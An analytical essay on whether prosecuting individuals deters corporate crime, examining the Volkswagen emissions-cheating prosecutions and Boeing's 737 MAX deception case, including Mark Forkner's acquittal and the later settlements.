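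The case of TIGO Guatemala, a telecommunications company, shows why such checks matter. Its parent reported possible bribery in 2015, and the department closed its investigation in 2018. Two years later, prosecutors obtained new evidence from other sources and reopened the case. They found that the bribery had continued while they were closing the first investigation, and that some of the cash came from drug trafficking.

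### What data would show whether the policy worked

Garrett's rate covers only deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements. As more companies earn declinations, the rate will miss a growing share of the cases in which companies traded information for leniency. A better measure would include every company that received credit for cooperating and show how often prosecutors charged and convicted an individual. It would group cases by the year the investigation began, because a settlement in 2017 may reflect decisions prosecutors made long before the Yates memo.

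To test whether companies sacrifice junior staff, researchers would need to know the ranks of both the people companies named and the people prosecutors charged. If senior people made up much less than Garrett's 30 percent of defendants after 2015, the critics would have a stronger case. If companies often named senior managers whom prosecutors then did not charge, the problem would be the prosecutors or the evidence.

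Researchers could separate the effects of policy and staffing by comparing offices that lost many prosecutors with offices that lost few. Both work under the same rules, so if individual charges fell much more in the offices that lost many, that would suggest a lack of staff was the cause.

The department may already hold the most useful evidence, because the memo required prosecutors to write down why they had not charged the people who committed the misconduct. Even anonymous totals of those reasons would show how often prosecutors could not prove intent, ran out of time or thought a civil penalty was enough, but the department does not publish them.

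Counting settlements alone would take too long to show whether the charging rate has changed. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent reliably, a researcher would need about 290 settlements from before the policy change and 290 from after it. Collecting the second group would take almost ten years at the pace of 2016 to 2018. Paul Weiss counted only eight such settlements in 2025, and at that pace it would take more than 35 years.

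## Can prosecutors reach those who decided? The Volkswagen trials

The Volkswagen case offers detail that charging rates cannot on why prosecutors stop at a particular level of a company. For over a decade, American and German prosecutors have pursued people there, from engineers to chief executives. They have won convictions against an engineer, several managers and the former head of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, but not against Martin Winterkorn, who ran the whole group until September 2015 and denies the charges.

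### How the cars cheated and what regulators heard

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the airways and contribute to asthma. In its American plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted that around 2006 its staff realised they could not build a diesel engine that met strict new American limits and still appealed to buyers. Instead, they gave the engine software two settings, one that ran the emissions controls in full and one that turned them down.

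Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software compared readings such as the car's speed and running time with that pattern. Later versions also checked the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the emissions controls in full only if the readings matched a test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Such software is called a *defeat device*.

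Volkswagen needed a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for every model year. Its employees described the emissions system to the EPA and to California's air regulator without mentioning the second setting. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which two Volkswagen models far exceeded the emissions limit, and the regulators asked for an explanation. Volkswagen's employees blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. They then offered a recall and a software update that was supposed to solve the problem, but the update also made the software better at recognising a test.

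California's officials tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. The regulators refused to approve the 2016 models without a proper explanation. In August an employee told them the truth, against his superiors' instructions, and the company formally admitted it on 3 September. The EPA announced the violation two weeks later.

The company had therefore deceived regulators twice, first in its applications and then in more than a year of false answers. The second deception matters for the case against senior managers because someone who knew nothing about the device in 2006 could still have joined the cover-up in 2014 or 2015.

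### What the company paid

In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The obstruction charge came from employees deleting documents as the company prepared to confess. Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. It also accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor.

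The federal sentencing guidelines suggested a fine of at least $17 billion, about six times the fine Volkswagen paid. But the company had already agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion on a civil settlement, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners.

In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters, fined the company €1 billion under the German rules on corporate fines. Of this, €5 million was punishment for poor supervision of the department that developed the engines, an amount Volkswagen took in from sales every 11 minutes that year. The other €995 million took back the company's profit on 10.7 million cars, about €93 per car. In October, Munich prosecutors fined Audi €800 million, of which €5 million was again punishment.

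The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €31 billion in fines and legal settlements, according to ABC News' *Former Volkswagen boss Winterkorn goes on trial over diesel cars*. Shareholders bore most of that cost. One of them was the state of Lower Saxony, which holds a fifth of the votes and also received the €1 billion fine.

### The two men American prosecutors could arrest

James Liang, an engineer, helped develop the defeat device in Germany and moved to the United States in 2008. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in September 2016 and cooperated with prosecutors, who asked for three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. In August 2017 Judge Sean Cox gave him 40 months and a $200,000 fine. Cox said he hoped the sentence would deter other engineers and executives in the industry. The sentence may also have discouraged some of them from cooperating, since Liang had cooperated and still received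 more than prosecutors asked for.

Oliver Schmidt ran Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, where he dealt with regulators, until early 2015. He had moved back to Germany by the time the scandal broke, but FBI agents arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017 as he was returning home from a holiday in Florida. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to breaking the Clean Air Act. In December 2017 Cox sentenced him to seven years, the maximum for the two offences, and fined him $400,000.

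Schmidt told the judge that the company had misused him. He said his superiors had given him a script for a meeting with a California official in August 2015. Cox thought Schmidt had seen the cover-up as a chance to impress senior management and win promotion. Both accounts may be true, and together they describe the kind of pressure Coffee blamed for the cheating at Ford. Schmidt later moved to a German prison and went free in early 2021, after about four years in custody.

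In January 2017 the Justice Department announced the plea deal with Volkswagen along with charges against Schmidt and five more senior colleagues. Yates, who was still deputy attorney general, had called for such charges in her memo. By early 2019 prosecutors had charged 13 people, including Winterkorn. But only two Volkswagen managers had received American prison sentences by July 2025, according to The Independent's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn*.

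The main obstacle was extradition. Germany's constitution allows the government to extradite its citizens only to other EU countries and international courts. A German executive charged in the United States can therefore stay at home, although he risks arrest if he travels abroad. Liang and Schmidt went to prison in the United States more because Liang lived in California and Schmidt went on holiday to Florida than because of their rank or share of the blame.

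German prosecutors can try German citizens for crimes with victims abroad, and they have pursued several of the people on the American list. The extradition rule therefore moved these cases to German courts instead of ending them. But the German cases took much longer than the American ones and mostly ended in lighter sentences.

### Audi's former chief executive

Munich prosecutors arrested Rupert Stadler, then Audi's chief executive, in June 2018. A court kept him in custody for four months because it feared he would influence witnesses. His trial began in September 2020, and in June 2023 he became the first former member of Volkswagen's main board to be convicted in the scandal.

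The court convicted Stadler of fraud by omission. It found that he had realised by the summer of 2016 that some of Audi's diesel engines might also contain illegal software, but let dealers sell the cars until early 2018 without warning them. Under German law, prosecutors can prove intent by showing that a defendant thought the harm was possible and accepted it, which Stadler eventually admitted.

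He denied the charges for more than two years, then confessed in return for a suspended sentence, a deal that Il Sole 24 Ore's *Volkswagen, German Supreme Court reopens Dieselgate case* also mentions. The sentence was 21 months, and the court also ordered him to pay €1.1 million. An appeal was still pending in July 2025.

This was easier to prove than what he knew before September 2015, because once the scandal was public, the head of Audi could hardly claim he had no reason to check the company's engines. The conviction is therefore weak evidence that prosecutors can prove a chief executive knew of a lie while it was still secret.

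### The first Braunschweig verdict

German prosecutors treated the buyers of the cars as the main victims and charged the managers with fraud. The first large trial in Braunschweig ran from September 2021 to May 2025 and ended with the conviction of all four defendants. The court sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drivetrain electronics to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences, including 15 months for the most senior defendant, the former head of development for the Volkswagen brand.

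None of the four sentences is final. The convicted men consider themselves scapegoats and have appealed, and no decision was in sight in early November 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*. The two facing prison will not have to begin their sentences before the appeal court rules.

The man who led diesel development at one of the world's largest car makers was hardly one of the junior employees whom critics of the Yates memo feared companies would sacrifice. He and his colleagues may still be right that their superiors shared the blame. That would not make them innocent, but it might explain why they find the result unfair.

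| Person | Country | Outcome | Years after September 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang, engineer | US | 40 months in prison | 1.9 |
| Oliver Schmidt, head of a US office | US | 7 years in prison | 2.2 |
| Fourth Braunschweig defendant | Germany | Suspended sentence, under appeal | 9.7 |
| Head of drivetrain electronics | Germany | 2 years 7 months in prison, under appeal | 9.7 |
| Head of diesel development | Germany | 4 years 6 months in prison, under appeal | 9.7 |
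| Head of development, Volkswagen brand | Germany | 15 months suspended, under appeal | 9.7 |
| Rupert Stadler, chief executive of Audi | Germany | 21 months suspended, €1.1 million | 7.8 |
| Martin Winterkorn, chief executive of the group | Germany | No verdict | More than 11 |

Nobody above the head of diesel development has received an unsuspended prison sentence, but this does not prove that the courts were lenient towards senior people. The brand's head of development took that post in 2013, long after others had built the device, and Stadler confessed to a later and narrower offence. An American judge sentenced Liang and Schmidt, who are both German, under a different legal system. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of rank from the effects of country, confession and each man's role.

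### Trials that may last until 2028

Two more trials opened in Braunschweig in November 2026. The first is the fourth major fraud trial there and concerns three former managers. Prosecutors accuse them of helping to develop the defeat device or failing to stop its further development, and accuse one of them of also giving false testimony. On the first day, 2 November, one defendant stayed away, citing his health. The judge did not accept his excuse but adjourned without hearing the charges. The court also issued an arrest warrant for one of the three but had lifted it by 19 November, dpa-AFX reported in *VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

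The fifth and last trial opened on 24 November against six former managers and employees. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the illegal software and failing in their duty to stop the company from making and selling more than nine million cars with it. The court has set more than 150 trial dates, the last in December 2028, and is now hearing four diesel trials in parallel.

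The accusation against the six resembles one of failing in the duty to prevent offences under American food and drug law, but German prosecutors have to prove that each defendant knew about the software.

Half of the 18 suspects in the fourth and fifth cases will never get a verdict. Prosecutors dropped the charges against eight of the 11 suspects in the fourth case in return for payments, and the case against one of the seven in the fifth ended on conditions before the trial. Such deals save the courts years of hearings, but they leave open what these people knew, and the law still treats them as innocent. Brahmann (2026) wrote in *VW-Dieselskandal*, a report on the restart of the fourth trial, that the proceedings show responsibility for the scandal is still unsettled.

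### The case against Martin Winterkorn

No court has convicted Winterkorn of any offence. He resigned a few days after the EPA's announcement in September 2015, and prosecutors in the United States and Germany later charged him.

The American indictment, made public in May 2018, accuses Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud. It alleges that colleagues warned him in May 2014 that regulators might look for a defeat device. It also alleges that they explained how the company was deceiving regulators at a meeting on 27 July 2015, and that he agreed to continue. Because he lives in Germany, he has never stood trial on these charges.

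He faces three sets of charges in Germany, as ABC News explained when his trial opened:

- **Fraud.** Prosecutors say he knew about the software by May 2014 at the latest and let the company go on selling the cars.
- **Market manipulation.** They say he withheld information that investors were entitled to.
- **False statements.** They say he lied to a parliamentary inquiry in 2017.

The maximum sentence is ten years. Winterkorn says he learned of the cheating only shortly before the EPA announced it. His lawyer, Felix Doerr, argued that being chief executive did not make Winterkorn responsible for every aspect of the scandal.

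The dispute is mostly about what Martin Winterkorn knew in 2014. Volkswagen has confirmed that a memo about the American road tests went into his weekend reading on 23 May 2014, but says it has no record of whether he read it. A second memo in November estimated that the problem would cost about €20 million, which would not have alarmed the head of a company with annual sales of some €200 billion.

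Even if prosecutors prove that he read the first memo, they will show only that he knew regulators might suspect a defeat device. He could still have believed there was none. American prosecutors could try to argue that he deliberately avoided finding out, and German prosecutors that he thought cheating was possible and accepted it. Both arguments depend on what he was thinking, and a memo in a weekend folder is weak evidence of that.

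The July 2015 meeting could yield better evidence because several people were in the room. But some of them were suspects themselves and had an obvious reason to say that the boss knew. The meeting also took place only about five weeks before the company confessed. Evidence from the meeting could support convicting him of joining the cover-up, but it would not show that he had known about the cheating for most of the nine years it lasted.

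### A trial that stopped after a few days

The Braunschweig court planned to try Winterkorn together with the four managers in 2021. The indictment for all five was 692 pages long, and the case file was about 75,000 pages. Because Winterkorn was in poor health, the court separated his case and postponed it.

Winterkorn's own trial opened on 3 September 2024, when he was 77. He rejected all criminal responsibility in court. Within days he had an accident at home that put him in hospital, and the hearings stopped. On 1 October the court cancelled the remaining dates because it could not resume within the time the law allows, according to Fortune's *Volkswagen ex-boss Martin Winterkorn has dieselgate trial suspended until 2025* (2024). The court hoped to start the trial again in 2025.

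Instead, on 1 July 2025, the court provisionally closed the proceedings because he was not well enough to stand trial. It called this a temporary impediment and said an expert would continue to review his health, so the trial could restart if he recovers. He is now 79, and in November 2026 his case was still provisionally closed.

The court has not judged the evidence, so this outcome is neither an acquittal nor a finding that the evidence was weak, and nobody can say how the case would have ended. It shows how delay protects senior people in particular, since they tend to be older when an offence comes to light. Winterkorn was 68 in September 2015. If he had stayed in the first Braunschweig trial and his health had held, he would have been 78 at the verdict and older still when the appeal ended.

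### Who pays for the executives' mistakes

Volkswagen also made civil claims against its former leaders, which did not require it to show that they had known about the cheating. In 2021 the company concluded that Winterkorn had been negligent from 27 July 2015 because he failed to investigate the use of the software promptly and to ensure that American regulators received truthful answers. It accused Stadler of failing, from September 2016, to have Audi's larger engines properly investigated. Winterkorn denied breaching his duties.

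Winterkorn agreed to pay €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025). The company's directors' and officers' insurers were to pay about €270 million more. Winterkorn's share was less than his 2014 pay of about €16 million and less than 0.04 percent of what the scandal cost the company. Stadler's share compares with about €300 million in damage attributed to him, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026).

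Accepting small payments can make sense for the company, because no individual could repay €31 billion and a lawsuit might have taken years and recovered little. But the settlement is a weak deterrent, because insurers were to provide more than nine-tenths of the money.

Shareholders approved the deal in July 2021, but some of them sued. On 30 September 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof (2025), Germany's highest civil court, overturned much of the lower courts' approval. It declared the vote on the insurers' settlement void. It sent the votes on Winterkorn's and Stadler's payments back to the appeal court in Celle, partly because Volkswagen had not let shareholders ask what the two men owned. Without knowing Winterkorn's wealth, shareholders could not judge whether €11.2 million was a reasonable sum to accept from him.

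At its general meeting in June 2026, Volkswagen tried again, asking shareholders to approve a new agreement with the insurers and to confirm the 2021 vote on Winterkorn's settlement (Volkswagen, 2026). The insurers would now pay about €278 million, and the company would give up further claims against a wider group of current and former board members. Shareholders agreed to both, but an investors' association, the SdK, challenged the votes in court. According to *VW-Vergleich vor Gericht* (Fiedler, 2026), the association complains that shareholders still knew too little about matters such as Winterkorn's wealth and who would benefit from the waiver. The regional court in Hanover now has to decide.

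In a further setback for Stadler's settlement, the Celle court declared the shareholders' approval of it invalid on 14 October 2026, ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reported. Neither man's settlement is secure more than five years after the company announced them.

The same general meeting voted on another term for Hans Dieter Pötsch, chairman of the supervisory board, which oversees management. In 2020, Volkswagen had paid €9 million to end a market manipulation case against Pötsch and Herbert Diess, then the chief executive. Neither man admitted wrongdoing or was convicted, and Pötsch kept his post.

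### Delay and deterrence

Delay also weakens the threat of punishment for anyone who cares less about distant losses than immediate ones. The manager in the earlier hypothetical example weighed a $1 million bonus against a 20 percent chance of detection. Detection would cost him $2 million in future earnings and perhaps bring a prison term he would pay $5 million to avoid. The example assumed prison would follow immediately.

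Suppose instead that the verdict comes 19 years after the lie, roughly the time between the first work on the defeat device and the Braunschweig convictions. If the manager discounts future losses by only 3 percent a year, the threat of prison is worth

$5 million / 1.03¹⁹ ≈ $2.85 million

to him when he makes the decision. Even if conviction is certain once the authorities detect the lie, his expected loss is

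0.20 × $2 million + 0.20 × $2.85 million = $0.97 million,

which is slightly less than the bonus. Prosecutors were responsible for only about half of that delay, because the cheating stayed secret for the first nine years. Better testing could have shortened the first half, and faster trials the second.

The Volkswagen case cannot show whether punishing individuals deters others. The engineers made their choice around 2006, so their punishment after 2015 could not have influenced it. Audi's conduct after the scandal is slightly more informative. The Munich court found that Stadler let dealers sell suspect cars until early 2018. By then, Volkswagen had pleaded guilty and Liang and Schmidt had been sentenced. Those examples within his own group evidently did not make him stop the sales at once. But this is only one case, and he may have thought his legal position was different.

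Other car makers may have taken the warning more seriously. But even if emissions cheating has become rarer since 2015, the prison sentences may not be the reason. The European Union began to require emissions tests on the road in 2017, which made a device designed to recognise a laboratory much less useful. American regulators also added tests that manufacturers could not predict. Because the prosecutions and the new tests came at almost the same time, their effects are hard to separate.

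## Can one employee answer for a company's deception? Boeing and its chief technical pilot

American prosecutors charged 13 people over Volkswagen's cheating, but only one over Boeing's deception of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about its 737 MAX airliner. That person was Mark Forkner, the aircraft's former chief technical pilot. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022.

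### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up during a tight, high-speed turn. Airline pilots would not normally fly this turn, but the aircraft had to handle it safely to win approval. Boeing corrected the pitch-up with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail.

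MCAS originally worked only at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. In March 2016 Boeing extended the range down to 0.2, so that it covered almost every speed the aircraft flies at, including those around takeoff and landing.

Two FAA groups assessed the aircraft. One decided whether it was airworthy, and Boeing told that group about the change. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing told this group in 2015 that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn and did not correct that until after the first crash, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the company.

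Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Pilots could complete "Level B" training in a few hours on a computer or tablet. "Level D" training required a full-flight simulator, which cost millions of dollars, and pilots could not fly passengers while they completed it. Boeing wanted nothing above Level B, and at least one airline was entitled to compensation if the FAA required more.

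Boeing had worried about this for years. Jacobsen (2024), a former FAA engineer, told a Senate committee that the minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a warning of "a greater certification and training impact" if the company emphasized that MCAS was new.

In July 2017 the training group published its report, which required only Level B training. Neither the report nor the pilots' manuals mentioned MCAS. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down because a single sensor gave faulty readings. The criminal cases concerned what Boeing told the training group and did not address why its engineers had let such a powerful system depend on one sensor.

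### The 2021 agreement

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and deferred the prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2,513.6 million:

- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty
- $1,770 million to airlines for their losses while the aircraft was grounded
- $500 million to the families of the people killed

The total makes the punishment look larger than it was. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *John Coffee on Corporate Crime Boeing and Throwing Employees Under the Bus*, Coffee points out that Boeing would have had to compensate the airlines anyway, and that the agreement let it count payments it had already made. The penalty itself was less than 10 percent of the total.

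Prosecutors set the penalty equal to what Boeing thought it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine of that size left the deception profitable on average unless punishment was certain. Boeing probably gained more than it saved on training, because the lighter requirement also made the aircraft more attractive to airlines that might have bought from Airbus. The 20-month grounding cost Boeing far more than the fine, but it resulted from the crashes. If MCAS had been better designed, the authorities might never have discovered the deception.

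Boeing admitted that it had conspired to deceive the training group through two technical pilots, Forkner and his deputy, whom the agreement does not name. It accepted that both men learned of the change in November 2016 and hid it. It also accepted that they acted within their jobs and partly for Boeing's benefit, both of which American law requires for a company to be guilty of its employees' crimes. Boeing further accepted that the deputy misled the FAA again after the first crash. Prosecutors never charged the deputy, so no court has tested that account.

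Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because the misconduct was not widespread "nor facilitated by senior management". They added that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the change. This shows that after a two-year investigation, prosecutors did not think the evidence implicated senior managers. The agreement did not formally clear those managers, however, because it left prosecutors free to charge anyone.

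When prosecutors calculated the fine, they also counted it against Boeing that someone with "substantial authority" had taken part in the offence, condoned it or wilfully ignored it. The sentencing guidelines use that term broadly enough to cover an employee outside management who has wide discretion, so prosecutors may have meant Forkner himself. If so, this is consistent with what they wrote about senior management.

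Boeing did not report the offence, and its response hindered the investigation for the first six months. It later shared what it knew about the individuals involved and received partial credit for cooperating.

### The case against Mark Forkner

A grand jury indicted Forkner on 14 October 2021. In the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, Criminal Division head Kenneth Polite presented the case as a warning to anyone thinking of criminally obstructing a regulator.

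The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) contained two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so prosecutors named two airlines as the victims, later identified as Southwest and American. They alleged that Forkner hid the change to MCAS from the FAA and then sent both airlines the incomplete training report. The airlines, unaware of the change, kept paying Boeing tens of millions of dollars for aircraft. Each wire fraud count was based on an invoice Boeing sent electronically.

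In February 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the two counts against Forkner about aircraft parts. He ruled that the law covers only tangible parts and that MCAS is "intangible computer code", as *U.S. judge dismisses two charges against former Boeing 737 MAX technical pilot* reported. Boeing had conceded in its own agreement that MCAS was an aircraft part. The concession did the company no harm, but Forkner faced up to 20 years in prison on those two counts and so had good reason to contest the point.

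The prosecution relied heavily on messages that Forkner sent his deputy on 15 November 2016, after a flight simulator session. He wrote that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2 and was "running rampant" in the simulator, and added, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The deputy replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. A week later, Forkner proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft report because it was "outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request in January 2017.

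The word "unknowingly" helped both sides. It suggests that Forkner believed what he told the FAA in 2015. But if he was describing a real change to the aircraft, he knew from that day that the FAA had been misinformed, and his later requests were deceptive.

The trial opened in Fort Worth on 18 March 2022. Stacey Klein, who led the FAA's work on training for the aircraft, told the jury that she had relied on Forkner to report design changes. She said he had repeatedly assured her that pilots would never meet the conditions in which MCAS activated. "He lied," she said. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner had called him some time after the simulator session and that he had confirmed the change to Forkner.

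The defence argued that Forkner had told Klein what he knew, because Boeing's engineers had never informed him of the change. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* describes how his lawyers attacked the evidence that he knew:

- **The messages.** The only defence witness, a Boeing test pilot named Barry St. Germain, said that Forkner had reported a simulator malfunction that day. In the conditions the simulator was reproducing, he said, the real MCAS could not have activated.
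- **The phone call.** Forkner's lawyers said there was no email, text or memo to show that it had taken place.
- **The engineering document.** Boeing's engineers kept sending Forkner's team a description of MCAS that they had never updated with the change.

His lawyers also argued that the FAA knew about the change anyway and that it was immaterial, as they summarized for a legal conference in Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022). Prosecutors had themselves cited Boeing's disclosure to other FAA staff as a reason not to impose a monitor on the company. But the officials who knew were not the ones deciding on training, which weakens the argument.

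Forkner did not testify. On 23 March the jury acquitted him on all four counts after deliberating for less than two hours, according to the Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*. Courthouse News reported that the jury took less than one hour.

### The scapegoat argument in court

Forkner's lawyers told the jury that Boeing and FAA officials had made him a scapegoat to avoid blame for the crashes. His lead lawyer, David Gerger, said in his opening statement that Boeing's directors, not Forkner, had pushed for less training to save money.

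Being a scapegoat is not a legal defence. An employee who knowingly lies to a regulator to please his superiors is still guilty, even if the superiors deserve more of the blame. But the scapegoat argument gave jurors a reason to doubt the witnesses. Loffing still worked for Boeing, which had promoted him to vice president in 2020, and Klein's agency had approved the aircraft.

Coffee believes the jurors acquitted Forkner because they saw him as a scapegoat. He says Boeing "threw a junior employee under the bus", although he does not claim that Forkner was innocent. AviationPros attributes the verdict more to doubts about what Forkner knew. Jurors do not have to give reasons, but the little that is public from the jury fits the second explanation better. According to Godlewski's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*, one juror called the case more of a "corporate and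 regulatory failure of communication", though this is the opinion of only one of the 12 jurors.

If jurors dislike seeing one employee blamed for a company's failure, prosecutors in future cases will struggle to convict anyone at his level unless they also charge someone above him. But if the jurors only doubted the phone call, one email confirming it might have changed the verdict.

The trial did not show who else was to blame. AviationPros notes that the court never explored how management's instruction to minimize training affected Forkner's team, or how Boeing missed the flaws in MCAS. Judge O'Connor reminded jurors that they were not trying Forkner for the crashes.

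### How a company can admit what a jury does not find

The facts Boeing admitted are hard to reconcile with Forkner's acquittal. Boeing's guilt rested entirely on Forkner and his deputy, the only conspirators in the account it signed. If Forkner did not know about the change, that account is wrong on its central point.

Boeing's admission and Forkner's acquittal can both stand legally. The admission did not bind Forkner, so prosecutors had to prove their case against him with witnesses whom his lawyers could question. The acquittal means that they did not prove wire fraud beyond a reasonable doubt, but it does not establish that he told the truth. They cannot try him again on the same charges.

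The accusations also differed. Boeing admitted obstructing the FAA's work, while prosecutors accused Forkner of cheating airlines out of money. A juror could have believed that he misled Klein but doubted that he was trying to defraud Southwest.

Boeing also had much more reason to settle than Forkner, who faced up to 80 years in prison. It could end the case by giving up what it had saved, without a conviction that might have endangered its government contracts. When the messages became public in 2019, Boeing blamed a simulator glitch, as Forkner's lawyers later did, but in 2021 it accepted that he had recognized MCAS operating at low speed. A company's admission is therefore weak evidence of what a particular employee knew, especially when he had no say in it.

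A second jury considered the deception in 2026, in LOT Polish Airlines' $153 million suit against Boeing. LOT argued that Boeing had defrauded it by concealing the change to MCAS. Boeing replied that it had not defrauded LOT in their own dealings, according to Exlitem. The jury rejected the claim on 22 May after three hours, Catchpole (2026) reported.

| | Boeing's 2021 agreement | Forkner's trial | LOT's lawsuit |
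|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Conspiracy to obstruct the FAA by deceit | Wire fraud | Fraud |
| Alleged victim | US government | Southwest and American | LOT |
| Who decided the facts | Prosecutors and Boeing, by agreement | Jury | Jury |
| Proof required | No trial | Beyond reasonable doubt | "Clear, cogent, and convincing evidence" |
| Result | Boeing admitted the facts | Not guilty | Boeing not liable |

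Both juries had to decide whether someone had defrauded an airline. No jury has decided whether Boeing conspired to deceive the FAA, although that charge best fits what the company admitted.

### The company's case after the acquittal

Prosecutors had negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the victims' families. In February 2023 Judge O'Connor, who was also handling Boeing's case, found that this had violated the families' rights, but held that he had no power to change the agreement.

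In January 2024, as the agreement's three-year term was ending, a panel blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight, drawing new attention to Boeing's safety (Fortune, 2024). In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Prosecutors wrote that senior executives had prioritized moving aircraft through the factories, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Execs Prioritized Production Over Quality, DOJ Says* (2024). That accusation concerned the years after the crashes, so it does not contradict what prosecutors had written about senior management's part in the original deception.

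Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept a monitor. Some families objected that the agreed facts were too limited and, in a *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), asked the judge to consider many more. Judge O'Connor rejected the plea on 5 December for other reasons. He objected to a requirement to consider diversity when choosing the monitor, and to the small role the deal gave the court in supervising Boeing.

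The deal that replaced it was more lenient in important ways. Under the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed on 29 May, Boeing avoided a conviction and hired a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. It agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion:

- $243.6 million as a further criminal penalty
- $444.5 million to the families, in equal shares of about $1.28 million for each person killed
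- at least $455 million for its own compliance, quality and safety programmes, counting what it had spent since July 2024

Boeing's criminal fines, including the 2021 penalty, came to $487.2 million, which was the legal maximum and twice what the company had saved on training. Boeing had accepted in 2021 that the facts amounted to a crime, and it did so again even though a jury had acquitted Forkner more than three years earlier.

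Prosecutors asked the court to drop the charge, arguing that a jury might clear Boeing and spare it any further punishment. They had some reason to worry after losing the Forkner case. *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025) reports that the families of 110 victims supported settling the case or did not oppose it, while nearly 100 families objected. Catherine Berthet, whose daughter died in Ethiopia, asked the judge not to let Boeing "buy its freedom".

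On 6 November 2025 Judge O'Connor dismissed the case. He wrote that the agreement did not secure "the necessary accountability" to keep air passengers safe, Yamat and Stengle reported. But he held that he could not refuse dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest, since it had given reasons and not acted in bad faith. Coffee had accused the parties of steering the original case to a court likely to favour Boeing. That suspicion is less persuasive given that the judge later rejected one deal and criticized the next.

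Families appealed. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), decided on 31 March, three judges ruled against them:

- The challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot, because that agreement had stopped binding anyone once Boeing broke it.
- Prosecutors had consulted the families properly about the 2025 deal, in a video call two weeks before they signed it.
- The law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest.

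The judges added that prosecutors could file the charge again if Boeing broke the new agreement. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). By September, payments to the families were about to begin (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

### What each side learns from the case

Supporters of individual liability tend to think that prosecutors chose the wrong defendant. The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* criticizes them for targeting a "relatively mid-level employee" while senior officers and directors escaped. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, blamed senior leaders for a "culture of concealment", Travel Radar reported. The 2013 minutes partly support him, since they show that people at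 Boeing saw a reason to play down MCAS long before Forkner sent his messages. But they do not show that any senior manager knew in 2016 or 2017 that the training group had been misinformed, and a prosecutor would need evidence of that.

Prosecutors may also have chosen the wrong charge. Legal experts considered the wire fraud case weak, according to Law360's *Ex-Boeing Pilot's Acquittal In 737 Max Trial A DOJ Flop* (2022). If prosecutors had charged Forkner with making false statements to the FAA, they would not have had to prove a scheme to take the airlines' money. They would still have had to prove that he knew about the change, the main point his lawyers disputed.

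The dates are the best evidence for supporters of entity liability. Boeing extended MCAS's range in March 2016, and the training group provisionally chose Level B in August without knowing about the change. Even on the prosecution's account, Forkner did not learn of it until November. So for eight months, the company failed to tell its technical pilots what its engineers knew. Convicting Forkner would not have fixed that failure. Boeing has since moved the technical pilots into the same organization as its flight test team and written new rules for how they communicate with regulators.

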